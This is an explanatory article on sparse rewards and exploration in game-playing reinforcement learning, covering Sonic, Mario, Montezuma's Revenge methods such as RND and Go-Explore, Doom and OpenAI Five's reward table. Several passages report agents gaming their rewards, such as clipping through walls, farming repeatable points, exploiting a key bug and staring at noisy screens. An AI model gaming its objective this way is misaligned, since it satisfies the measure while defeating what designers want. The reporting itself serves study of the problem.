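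Jumps can cause the same difficulty over a much shorter distance. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) notes that Mario needs up to 12 identical actions in a row to clear a tall pipe or a wide gap. With the 14 actions available in that version, the chance of randomly choosing a given action 12 times in a row is about one in 57 trillion. During training, the researchers repeated each chosen action for six steps, so the agent would need only about two identical choices, a chance of one in 196.

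An agent can also learn to avoid a hazard because it has died there before. Suppose dying loses the agent 50 points, getting past the hazard leads to a gain of 50, and the agent succeeds one time in three. An attempt then loses 16.7 points on average. If the agent loses 0.1 points for each step it stands still, standing still forever loses only 10 points at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent should stay where it is. A more skilful agent should go on, but this one no longer has a reason to make the attempts that would improve its skill.

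The Sonic reward has no penalty for dying, so this calculation doesn't carry over directly. But agents act on predicted returns, which can be wrong. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), written by an entrant in a contest on the Sonic benchmark, describes a Rainbow agent that crossed two spiked balls early in a run, went back to the left, then paced up and down in front of them. The analysis suggests that the agent had learned to associate the crossing with a lower score. This is a guess from one video. Another possibility is that the agent had already been past the spiked balls, so a reward for new maximum distance would give it nothing for crossing them again until it beat its earlier record.

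### How the agents did

Each agent had a million steps on each test level, or about 18 hours of play. The score is the average reward per episode over all that time, so it depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how far it gets. Four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

| Player | Average score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7,438 | not reported |
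| PPO, trained on other levels first ("joint PPO") | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow, trained on other levels first | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| JERK, a scripted method | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| PPO | 1,489 | 1,755 |

JERK, short for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", has no neural network and ignores the screen. It runs right for 100 steps, jumping now and then. If its total reward hasn't risen, it runs left for 70 steps, jumping periodically, and then tries again. As training goes on, it spends more of its time replaying its best sequences of actions. This crude method beat PPO, which suggests that PPO explored very badly, though Nichol and colleagues also credit JERK's perfect memory.

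The clearest sign of a stall in the results is in the first act of Hydrocity Zone. Rainbow's final score there was 867.2 in every run, whether or not it had trained on other levels first, so the agents must have been stopping at the same place. JERK's final score averaged 3,896 and joint PPO's averaged 2,822. The level contains a door that opens when Sonic jumps on a button, but Nichol and colleagues don't say whether the Rainbow agents stopped there.

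JERK's fixed retreat of 70 steps would be too short for the invented detour of 150 steps. In *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis*, JERK went back and forth at a spring for the rest of the episode. The contest entrant also found places where Sonic gained about 10 points while practically stuck. Since JERK retreats only when it gains nothing, those points kept it running into the obstacle. Raising the threshold for retreating to 50 points produced the entrant's best score on one contest level but no overall improvement.

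The training levels included the second act of Labyrinth Zone. After joint training, PPO scored 1,338 there and Rainbow 1,421, so both got through only about 15 percent of the level. By comparison, PPO scored 9,871 on the first act of Emerald Hill Zone. Both agents were rewarded for reaching a new maximum distance, so a penalty for retreat can't explain their low scores in Labyrinth Zone. Removing that penalty was not enough to solve the level, though it is unclear from the scores whether the agents failed at the detour itself.

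OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) opened the problem to outside teams and supplied recordings of people completing the levels. Entrants could use these to start an agent partway through a level, which would let it practise beyond a ledge it couldn't yet pass. The announcement also shows a PPO agent that had learned to slip through a level's walls to move right, so the distance reward could produce reward hacking as well as stalls.

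Of the 229 teams that submitted agents, OpenAI tested the top ten on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, and joint PPO scored 4,070 on the same levels. These scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark scores above because the levels were different.

Dharmaraja started from joint PPO and added a reward for reaching new screens, using a compact fingerprint of each image to decide whether it was new. This bonus gives an agent a reason to go left if that leads somewhere unfamiliar. The team also used colour images and allowed more button combinations, so the 622-point gain can't be credited to the bonus alone. The second-place team scored 4,446 with a tuned version of Rainbow and no pretraining, and OpenAI doesn't mention a bonus for new screens among that team's changes.

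Rewards for novelty can also run out in front of an obstacle. The Mario agent in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* was rewarded only for reaching situations it could not yet predict well, and it learned to cross more than 30 percent of the first level. On the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 at first, but only 98 after further training there. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point, and once everything before that point had become familiar, it received almost no reward and its policy slowly got worse.

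Combining novelty with progress worked better in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The researchers put a trap in front of a simulated humanoid that earned reward for walking forward. Trained on that reward alone, the humanoid got stuck in the trap in every run. Another version, which gave novelty more weight whenever progress stalled, also walked into the trap at first but then found its way out.

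### Rewarding checkpoints along the route

A designer who knows the route can put rewards on it. In the invented example, a checkpoint worth 10 points at the far end of the retreat would be worth 2.2 at the ledge, more than all the open ground beyond the detour is worth there. Several checkpoints would also make the route easier to find, because the agent could learn the way to the first one and explore from there. An agent that chooses its direction by coin toss needs about 22,500 steps to get 150 steps away, but only about 900 to get 30 steps away.

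*Celeste--AI*, a student project by Ponomarenko, Chang and colleagues, shows how much a single checkpoint can matter. In the first stage of Celeste Classic, a small, difficult platform game, the player starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right by jumping and dashing through the air. The students trained a network that received only the player's coordinates, and gave it 10 points for each checkpoint and for finishing the stage. An agent that skipped a checkpoint still got the points for it.

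When the students left out the fourth checkpoint, the agent often reached the ledge where that checkpoint would have been and fell off. Reaching the ledge earned nothing, and the next checkpoint was too far away to reach by luck. Many thousands of rounds of training didn't solve the problem. With the fourth checkpoint in place, the agent completed the stage consistently after 4,000 episodes, or about eight hours.

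This reward didn't penalise moving back, and the ledge was fairly easy to reach, so the failure looks like a problem of exploration. The students used a low discount factor, 0.9, but an agent that has never reached the next checkpoint has no reward there to discount. Most DQN agents choose fewer random actions as training goes on, regardless of how they are doing. The students instead reduced random actions according to how often the agent had reached the next checkpoint, so it kept experimenting where it was stuck and, elsewhere, repeated what already worked.

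The project covers one stage of one game. The students placed the checkpoints by hand, knowing where the agent would have to go, and the position of the fourth checkpoint gave the agent a good part of the solution. A reward for distance requires less knowledge of the level but is more likely to lead the agent in the wrong direction.

### Platform games since 2025

Checkpoints no longer have to be specific to one level. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents to play Mario with one point for each new stretch of 16 tiles and five points for winning. This is much like the Sonic reward for new maximum distance, but given in larger steps. They chose this reward to leave the agent room for short detours to collect coins or fight enemies, and they gave some agents extra rewards for doing so. They also limited how many kills would count in each stretch, because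 enemies can reappear. This prevents the kind of farming that went wrong in StarCraft.

The agents then played 1,000 levels they had never seen. An agent rewarded only for progress and winning beat 9.1 percent of them after training on 100 levels and 64.8 percent after training on 50,000. An agent that also earned points for coins and power-ups improved from 20.2 to 85.5 percent. The test was lenient, since a level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. Still, this is a large change from earlier agents that could play only the levels they had trained on.

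Surprisingly, the coin-collecting agent won more often than the agent whose only task was to finish. Coins may have served as extra checkpoints, or collecting them may have given the agent more practice at jumping. Arimura and colleagues didn't test these explanations or compare their checkpoints with a reward for every step to the right. Their results show that checkpoint rewards can work on many levels, but most of the measured improvement came from adding levels to the training set.

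Other recent work removes the option to move left, so the agent never has to decide whether to retreat. Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, rebuilt the game's first level as a grid on which Mario can stand still, move right or jump. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark for agents based on language models, also allows Mario to move only right, and the model chooses how high he jumps. This restriction makes learning easier and is reasonable on a level where nobody needs to go back, but good results on these versions are not evidence that an agent could handle a detour like the one in Labyrinth Zone.

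Ponnock and Ho gave their agents 0.5 points for each step to the right, −0.1 for standing still, −50 for dying and 100 for reaching the flag. In the simplest version of the level, which had gaps and pipes but no enemies or blocks, DQN reached the flag in only 10.6 percent of its final runs. Simpler methods that store in a table a separate estimate for every situation succeeded at least 98.8 percent of the time. When the researchers added blocks that earned points, DQN's success rate rose to 93.4 percent.

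Ponnock and Ho attribute the failure to DQN's training experience, which contained many deaths and few successes. With enemies in the level, DQN won 76.4 percent of its runs but stomped on fewer than half as many enemies as the table-based methods. They think the network had learned to treat every enemy as a danger, even though a successful stomp earned 5 points. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with a smaller penalty for dying.

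In another experiment, they kept the reward fixed and rearranged the level. They cut it into six pieces and trained agents with a Monte Carlo method, which updates its estimates at the end of each run from the rewards that followed each action. With the pieces in Nintendo's order, all ten agents learned to finish, winning 94.7 percent of their runs on average. With the order reversed, so that the hard parts came first, four of the ten ended with a success rate below 10 percent. An agent that dies near the start rarely sees the rest of the level. DQN won about 76 percent of its runs in either order.

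Distance rewards can also fail because the next level runs in another direction. *The First Setback* (2026) is a developer's account of training PPO on Contra, a game of running and shooting. The developer tuned a reward based on how far the screen had scrolled, and the agent learned to beat the first level. In the second level, the player moves up through a series of rooms and has to hit a target eight times to open the door to the next one. The scroll value in memory jumps by 256 at each new room.

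The developer found where the game stored the target's remaining health and added a small reward for every hit. The agent still didn't learn, because it kept dying before it landed enough hits for the reward to help. The developer concluded that PPO with this kind of network was unsuitable for Contra, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one set of experiments. The added reward was for the right behaviour and came at the right time, but the agent was too unlikely to earn enough of it by chance.

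## Montezuma's Revenge: a score too rare to learn from

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 platform game, mostly gives points for the right things, but an agent has to survive most of a dangerous room before it earns any. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through underground chambers in search of keys and treasure. The first level has 24 rooms. For years after DQN failed to score in the game, researchers used it to test whether an agent could learn from a reward it almost never reached by chance.

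### The way to the first key

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, divide the route to the first points into five stages. Joe must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a moving skull, and climb a third ladder to a key. He loses a life if he falls off a ledge or touches the skull. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, report that the route takes about 70 joystick decisions. Joe scores nothing until he takes the key, which he must then carry to a locked door. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its agent on this room alone, gives the rewards as 100 points for the key and 300 for the door.

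Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. At 15 actions a second, that is more than nine hours of play for one key. A calculation with invented inputs, chosen to match that rate, shows how the odds become so low. Suppose a player who presses buttons at random has a one in six chance of surviving each stage. The chance of surviving all five in a row is (1/6)⁵, or one in 7,776. If an attempt lasts 65 steps on average, random play reaches the key about once in 505,000 steps.

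The estimate multiplies the probabilities of stages rather than of single button presses because many sequences of presses will get Joe down a ladder. If only one sequence of 70 presses worked, with 18 actions to choose from each time, the chance of finding it at random would be one in an 88-digit number.

A random agent leaves the room even less often, once every few million steps, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They argue that the early agents' failure was not necessarily a failure of exploration, since random play does occasionally find the key. A training run of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions, enough to find about 100 keys if the agent always played at random. But DQN chooses fewer random actions as it trains, and each step that earns a key is one among half a million others.

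An ordinary agent makes some progress with far more training. Burda and colleagues' PPO agent averaged 2,497 points after nearly two billion frames, more than a year of continuous play. The average human score is 4,753.

### Counting visits to new situations

An *exploration bonus* rewards the agent for reaching states that are new to it, as the winning team in the Sonic contest did for new screens. On each step the agent receives

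r = e + i

where e is the game's own reward and i is the bonus. If the designer could count visits to every state, the bonus could be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far, including the current one. The first visit would earn 1 and the hundredth 0.1. In a video game, though, almost every screen differs by a few pixels from all earlier ones, so nearly every state would look new.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They used a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has already seen. Write ρ for the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it and ρ′ for its probability just afterwards. If these were simple frequencies, a screen that had appeared N times out of n would have

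ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a screen that made up 9 of the last 99 screens, ρ is 0.0909 and ρ′ is 0.1, and the formula returns the true count of 9. It also gives a useful count for a screen that has never appeared before. If seeing the screen raises its probability only from 0.0010 to 0.0015, its pseudo-count is about 2, because the model has already learned from similar screens.

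The bonus is

i = 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

which comes to 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100. Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time. It then grew roughly in line with the real count, though it stayed well below it.

Within 50 million frames, a DQN-style agent with this bonus learned to pass regularly through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. One of the five runs consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. That score overstates the method's overall performance, for which Burda and colleagues report 3,700 points in their comparison.

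### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, measures novelty without a density model. It uses two neural networks. The *target network* starts with random parameters and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The *predictor network* sees the same screen and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

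i(x) = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the screen, f is the target network, f̂ is the predictor, and θ stands for the predictor's adjustable parameters. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers the two networks output. If the target's output for a new room is (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor's is (0.2, 0.1), the bonus is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. After many visits the predictor might output (0.7, −0.3), and the bonus would fall to 0.01.

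This works because networks usually make smaller errors on images that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new examples of that digit.

They added the bonus to PPO, but while points stop counting at game over, as usual, the bonus carries on into the next game. Otherwise dying would cut the agent off from all the novelty it could still find, and it might avoid risky jumps. If the points carried over too, the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

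The two kinds of reward also have different discount factors, 0.99 for the bonus and 0.999 for the points. Rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart even for an ideal player. A reward 300 steps away keeps about 5 percent of its value at 0.99 and 74 percent at 0.999. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but also raising the factor for the bonus made them worse.

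The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for PPO without the bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the average rose to 10,070.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. In the best setting, one run explored 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best return of 6,700. Looking for novelty earned points along the way because an agent needs keys to open the doors to new rooms. The scores weren't consistently high, because an agent that isn't rewarded for points stops picking up objects once they have become familiar.

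Unlike potential-based shaping, a bonus like this can change which policy is best. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a skull, moved in and out between laser gates, or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and rarely appear in the agent's experience.

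The bonus also did little to help the agent plan over a whole level. The last room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. To reach the room, the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, which means giving up the immediate points for opening them. The RND agent rarely did this because the bonus gave it too little incentive.

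Normally the bonus fades as the agent learns, and the game's points regain their influence. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with the need to initialise the random network properly. The novelty-seeking Mario agent got worse because its bonus faded.

### The noisy-TV problem

Some bonuses never fade. Suppose an agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next screen, and it finds a television showing random static. It can't learn to predict the static, so it can keep earning the bonus by watching. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*. An agent trained on Pokémon Red stopped to look at animated flowers for a related reason.

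For example, if heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction for a fair coin toss is 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses have come before.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and a proposed solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The solution is to reward the agent for the reduction in its prediction error, not for the error itself. The coin's error stays at 0.25, so the agent would earn 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 from it. Burda and colleagues object that such measures of progress tend to take too much computation to use at scale.

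They also ran into the problem in Montezuma's Revenge, which contains no television, when they compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. Their version of the game used *sticky actions*, meaning that it sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one just chosen. This is a standard precaution against agents that memorise one sequence of moves. Near the edge of a room, the agent with the prediction-error bonus could not tell whether its next step would take it into the next room. It learned to go back and forth between two rooms, collecting the bonus, and averaged 400 points.

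RND avoids this trap because its predictor is trained to reproduce the target network's output for the current screen, not to predict what will happen next. That output is always the same for a given screen, so after enough crossings the predictor has learned it for both rooms and the bonus disappears.

Static is a harder case because every frame is a new image. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a 3D maze carried a noisy television that it could choose to watch at any time. RND gave its highest bonuses for watching, and the RND agent did no better than PPO without any bonus. So RND protects against randomness in which of several familiar screens comes next, but not against an endless supply of unfamiliar ones.

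The attraction is not always permanent. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action for changing the channel. This slowed learning drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

### Starting near the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen kept the reward unchanged and changed where the agent starts. They recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. They then trained an agent with PPO, beginning at the end of the recording.

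In the first room, for example, the agent starts right in front of the key and needs to make only one jump. Once it can do that, it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the normal starting position. The starting point moves back whenever at least 20 percent of attempts match or beat the demonstration's score from that point onwards. The agent can choose its own actions because it is rewarded only for points, not for imitating the person.

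In the first-room example, an agent starting at the top needs 7,776 attempts on average to get through all five stages once. An agent that learns the last stage first and works backwards needs about six attempts at each stage, or 30 in total. Both figures are too low for real training, which takes many successes at each stage, but the first grows exponentially with the number of stages while the second grows linearly.

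Salimans and Chen analyse a similar problem, a walk along a cliff where one of the two possible actions at each step sends the agent over the edge. For a walk of N steps, random exploration takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, while training backwards takes on the order of N². For a walk of 20 steps, that is about a million steps with random exploration and about 400 with training backwards.

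The trained agent scored 74,500, more than the demonstration. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known would reappear after a while. Training took 128 graphics processors two weeks and used about 50 billion frames, so they couldn't repeat the experiment to see how consistent the result was.

The score of 74,500 also comes from a version of the game without sticky actions. With them, the same agent averaged about 10,000. It had learned to play well near the recorded route but played badly when small disturbances took it elsewhere. The method also worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall, two other Atari games.

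### Go-Explore: remember, return, explore

Go-Explore applies the same idea but finds its own demonstrations. *Go-Explore* (2019) first described the method, and Ecoffet and colleagues published the full version in *Nature* in 2021. They attribute the poor exploration of earlier agents to two problems. In *detachment*, an agent loses track of a promising area and doesn't go back to it. In *derailment*, the agent's random exploratory moves prevent it from getting back to a distant place it has already reached.

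Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has visited and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a situation from the archive, favouring those it has seen least.
2. It returns there by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It stores any new situations, along with the actions that led to them. If it has found a better route to a known situation, it replaces the old one.

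To keep nearly identical screens from filling the archive, the method shrinks each image to a coarse grey version and treats matching versions as the same situation, called a *cell*. It chooses a cell to start from with probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of exploration steps that have visited that cell. The formula is almost the same as a count-based bonus, but it only determines where the agent starts and adds nothing to its reward.

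This search produces a list of button presses, which fails as soon as a sticky action disturbs it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore trained a network in a second phase, using a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method. They used recordings from ten searches as the demonstrations and switched on sticky actions.

Without game-specific knowledge, the search found routes worth an average of 24,758 points, and the trained agents averaged 43,791. The best earlier result under the same test conditions was 11,618.

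With knowledge of the game, the trained agents averaged 1,731,645, more than the human record of 1.2 million. For this version, the researchers defined a cell by Joe's position, the room, the level and the keys he was holding. They also made the search favour places next to unexplored ground and situations where Joe had more keys. Small hand-written programs extracted the information from the screen. The standard time limit of 400,000 frames, just under two hours, kept scores down. When the researchers removed it, one agent frequently passed 40 million points.

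A third version also used knowledge of the game but not saved emulator states, so its agent had to play its way back to each cell. To teach it to do this, Ecoffet and colleagues added a reward of 1 for each cell it reached along the stored route and 3 for the last one. These rewards resemble the checkpoints in Celeste, except that the agent discovers them itself. This version averaged 97,728 points.

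### What each remedy changes and needs

| Method | Adds to the reward | Starts partway through the game | Other help | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | Yes | No | None | 3,700 |
| RND | Yes | No | None | 8,152 |
| Backward from a demonstration | No | Yes | One human recording | About 10,000 |
| Go-Explore | No | Yes | None | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | No | Yes | Position, room, level and keys | 1,731,645 |
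| Go-Explore without saved states | Yes | No | Position, room, level and keys | 97,728 |

The scores are for games with sticky actions, except the pseudo-count score, which dates from before sticky actions were standard. The amounts of training also differ enormously, so the table is a rough guide.

The usual objection to starting partway through is that the real world has no saved states, so nobody can put a robot back exactly where it was before it fell. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, which can save and restore states, and that the second phase produces an agent that no longer needs saved states. This defence is reasonable as long as a good simulator exists.

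Demonstrations pose a different problem, because someone must first be able to play the game. Salimans and Chen described themselves as novices and needed the rewind tool to make a usable recording. Their result provides little evidence about tasks that no person can complete.

The objection to using game knowledge is that the designer has then done part of the agent's exploring. Building in the knowledge that rooms and keys matter raised Go-Explore's score about 40-fold, so its score of 1.7 million is poor evidence of how well it could do in an unfamiliar game.

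An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives better evidence than the table that changing the starting point can succeed where a bonus fails. Ecoffet and colleagues gave the arm the task of putting an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. They compared Go-Explore with PPO plus a count-based bonus, using the same cells for both. Go-Explore found a successful route in every search, while the bonus agent found no reward even after 50 times as many frames. The bonus agent never learned to grasp the object reliably, so it could not explore what came after.

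### The game in 2025 and 2026

Go-Explore showed years ago that a program can beat people at Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers still use the game because whether an agent can do this depends so much on what help it gets.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the highest score among recent papers that don't build in knowledge of the game's layout. Its method runs 128 copies of the game, and in each copy a player mostly repeats one random action for a short stretch. When a player dies, its copy restarts from the position of the surviving player with the most points. If there is a tie, it restarts from the position of the tied player whose screen has the highest RND error. If a whole group dies, its players go back to earlier saved positions.

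The search therefore uses RND's error to choose starting points, not as a reward. When Mhammedi and Cohan replaced it with a random choice, the search didn't finish the first level. The full search found routes worth 98,249 points on average after 400 million frames, and agents trained backwards from those routes averaged 196,312 with sticky actions. Go-Explore scored less than a quarter of that without game knowledge, but far more with it. The best novelty-bonus method in Mhammedi and Cohan's table scored about 14,500.

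That result still depends on saved states. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, doesn't use saved states, demonstrations or parallel copies of the game. It learns its own *options*, which are behaviours that last for many steps, such as moving right and climbing down a ladder. It first learns features of the game that change slowly as Joe moves around, such as which region he is in. Each option then earns reward for increasing or decreasing one of these features. A separate network decides when to use the options. This network learns only from the game's points, so the extra rewards don't compete with the score.

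With options, an agent needs only a handful of decisions to reach the first key, instead of 70. Some of the options Wayfarer learned in the first room also worked in rooms it had never visited, where they let it use ropes and avoid skulls. Wayfarer outscored the three other agents in the comparison on Montezuma's Revenge, but none of the four beat the human reference score after 200 million frames.

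Work on the older approaches continues too. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent rewarded for learning progress began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. *TopoExplore* (2026) still uses Go-Explore's cells based on game knowledge, which are defined by the room, level, keys and position read from the console's memory.

Stronger agents have also exposed faults in the score itself. In one treasure room, a player can collect 1,000 points over and over by repeating a particular sequence of actions, without moving on to the next level. Mhammedi and Cohan discard any test run with 30 or more such rewards in a row. Their search also found a previously undocumented bug. If Joe jumps from a rope to a skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points as though he had opened a door. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so he can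 fetch it and repeat the jump. The search could have stayed in that loop forever, like the boat in CoastRunners, so Mhammedi and Cohan treated triggering the bug as a death.

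## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Quake III: when only the final result counts

The first points in Montezuma's Revenge are about 70 decisions away, but in a match between two teams, the only result that matters can be thousands of decisions away. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a chess game at about 80 moves and a Go game at 150, while each player in Dota 2, a team strategy game, makes about 20,000 decisions. An agent rewarded only for winning has to work out which of those decisions helped.

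### Why kills alone taught a Doom agent too little

The problem appears on a small scale in the shooting game Doom. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for deathmatch, a mode in which the score is kills minus suicides. To score a point, the agent has to explore the map, find an enemy, aim, and hit it with a slow rocket. The agent makes several more decisions while the rocket is in the air, so the reward doesn't immediately follow the shot that earned it.

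The agent was a version of DQN, which stores its past steps and learns from small random batches of them, in this case 32 at a time. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for kills, and one stored step in 10,000 contains a kill. Only about one batch in 313 contains any reward. If the agent is also rewarded for picking up items, and picks one up once every 100 steps, more than one batch in four contains a reward.

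Lample and Chaplot therefore added rewards for picking up health, weapons and ammunition, and penalties for losing health and for shooting. The penalty for shooting had failed on an earlier version of the agent, which fired constantly in case an enemy walked into the line of fire. With a small penalty it kept firing, and with a large one it never fired.

They concluded that the agent couldn't reliably recognise enemies, in which case no penalty could have taught it when to shoot. So they also trained the network to predict whether an enemy was on the screen, taking the right answers from the game's software. After 65 hours of training, the best ratio of kills to deaths was over 4 with this extra task and less than 2 without it.

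A single network also tended to stay in one area and wait for enemies to arrive. Lample and Chaplot trained another network to take over when no enemy was in sight. They rewarded it for picking up items and gave it a small reward for the distance it had moved since the last step, which stopped it from turning in circles.

On three unfamiliar maps, this second network raised the average number of kills in 15 minutes from 32 to 43. On the training map, kills fell from 167 to 138 and suicides from 15 to 10, so the game's own deathmatch score fell from 152 to 128. Deaths fell by a larger proportion, from 36 to 25, which raised the ratio of kills to deaths from 4.64 to 5.52. Lample and Chaplot used that ratio as their main measure and counted the change as an improvement despite the lower score.

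### OpenAI Five's table of rewards

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy's base. Berner and colleagues used PPO to train OpenAI Five, an agent that controlled each of its team's heroes with a separate copy of the same network.

The researchers wrote its reward function at the start of the project, relying on their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of the main entries:

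| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |

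The agents receive a negative reward for a kill because they are also rewarded for the gold and experience it brings. If a kill brings 200 of each, the gold is worth 1.2 and the experience 0.4, and the deduction of 0.6 reduces the total from 1.6 to 1.0. Without the deduction, the agents would have earned more for killing than the designers intended.

A hero loses more reward for the same damage when its health is low. Falling from full health to half loses 0.56, and falling from half to zero loses 1.44. Healing earns the same amounts back, so a hero can't profit by getting hurt and recovering. This resembles potential-based shaping, which Berner and colleagues describe as a loose model for their reward. They add that its guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing it.

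OpenAI Five's designers subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. For a win, each hero on the winning team gains 5 points and each hero on the losing team loses 5. If every hero on both sides earns 3 points by gathering gold, every hero ends up with 0, so the two teams can't both do well by avoiding each other and collecting gold. But a team that gathers gold faster than its opponents could still benefit from a longer game.

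**Scaling over time.** Heroes become so powerful that the last part of a game produces far more kills and gold than the first. To stop training from concentrating on the end, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for the final result by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes played. A barracks is worth 6 points at the start, 3.6 after ten minutes and about 1.3 after half an hour. This also corrects an oddity in the table, which values a barracks more highly than winning. By the time a team is close to victory, the 5 points for winning are worth much more than any single building.

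**Team spirit.** A hero who earns only its own rewards has little reason to help the others. But if all five share everything equally, each hero's reward depends mostly on what the other four did, which makes it hard to learn from. The designers blended the two with a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1, which they called *team spirit*:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team average, and rᵢ is the reward used in training. Suppose a hero can sacrifice itself, losing 1 point, so that a teammate gains 2. The team average rises by 0.2. The hero's training reward for the sacrifice is −0.64 with τ = 0.3 and 0.2 with τ = 1. It is positive only if τ is above about 0.83.

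OpenAI Five's team spirit started at 0.3 and rose to 1 during training. In smaller experiments, agents with no team spirit learned fastest at first, but agents with a value of 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to work best late in training, because it matches the goal of winning as a team, but the experiments were too short to test that.

The table didn't prevent every bad habit. At one stage all five heroes stayed together on one of the map's three main paths and fought whoever came. This earned more in the short term but gave up the gold on the other two paths. The designers assigned heroes to paths at random and deducted 0.15 points for each second a hero spent on the wrong one. A later comparison found that this penalty made little difference, so it may have been unnecessary.

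In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 percent of them. People abandoned more than two-fifths of the games it won, but it still won 99.0 percent of the games when those are excluded. All these games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes.

### Training OpenAI's agents on wins alone

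Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded only the result, and they had to change the discount factor too. Their usual setting for early training had a *horizon* of 180 seconds, so a reward loses about 63 percent of its remaining value for every 180 seconds of delay. At the start of a 45-minute game, a reward for winning would be worth less than a millionth of its full value, compared with a little under half with a horizon of one hour.

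The researchers were surprised that the agents learned at all. They reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 100, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A side rated about 8 points higher wins 80 percent of the time, so the agents easily beat the scripted program but were far below professional level. They played poorly at the beginning of a game but learned to coordinate their fights towards the end of it.

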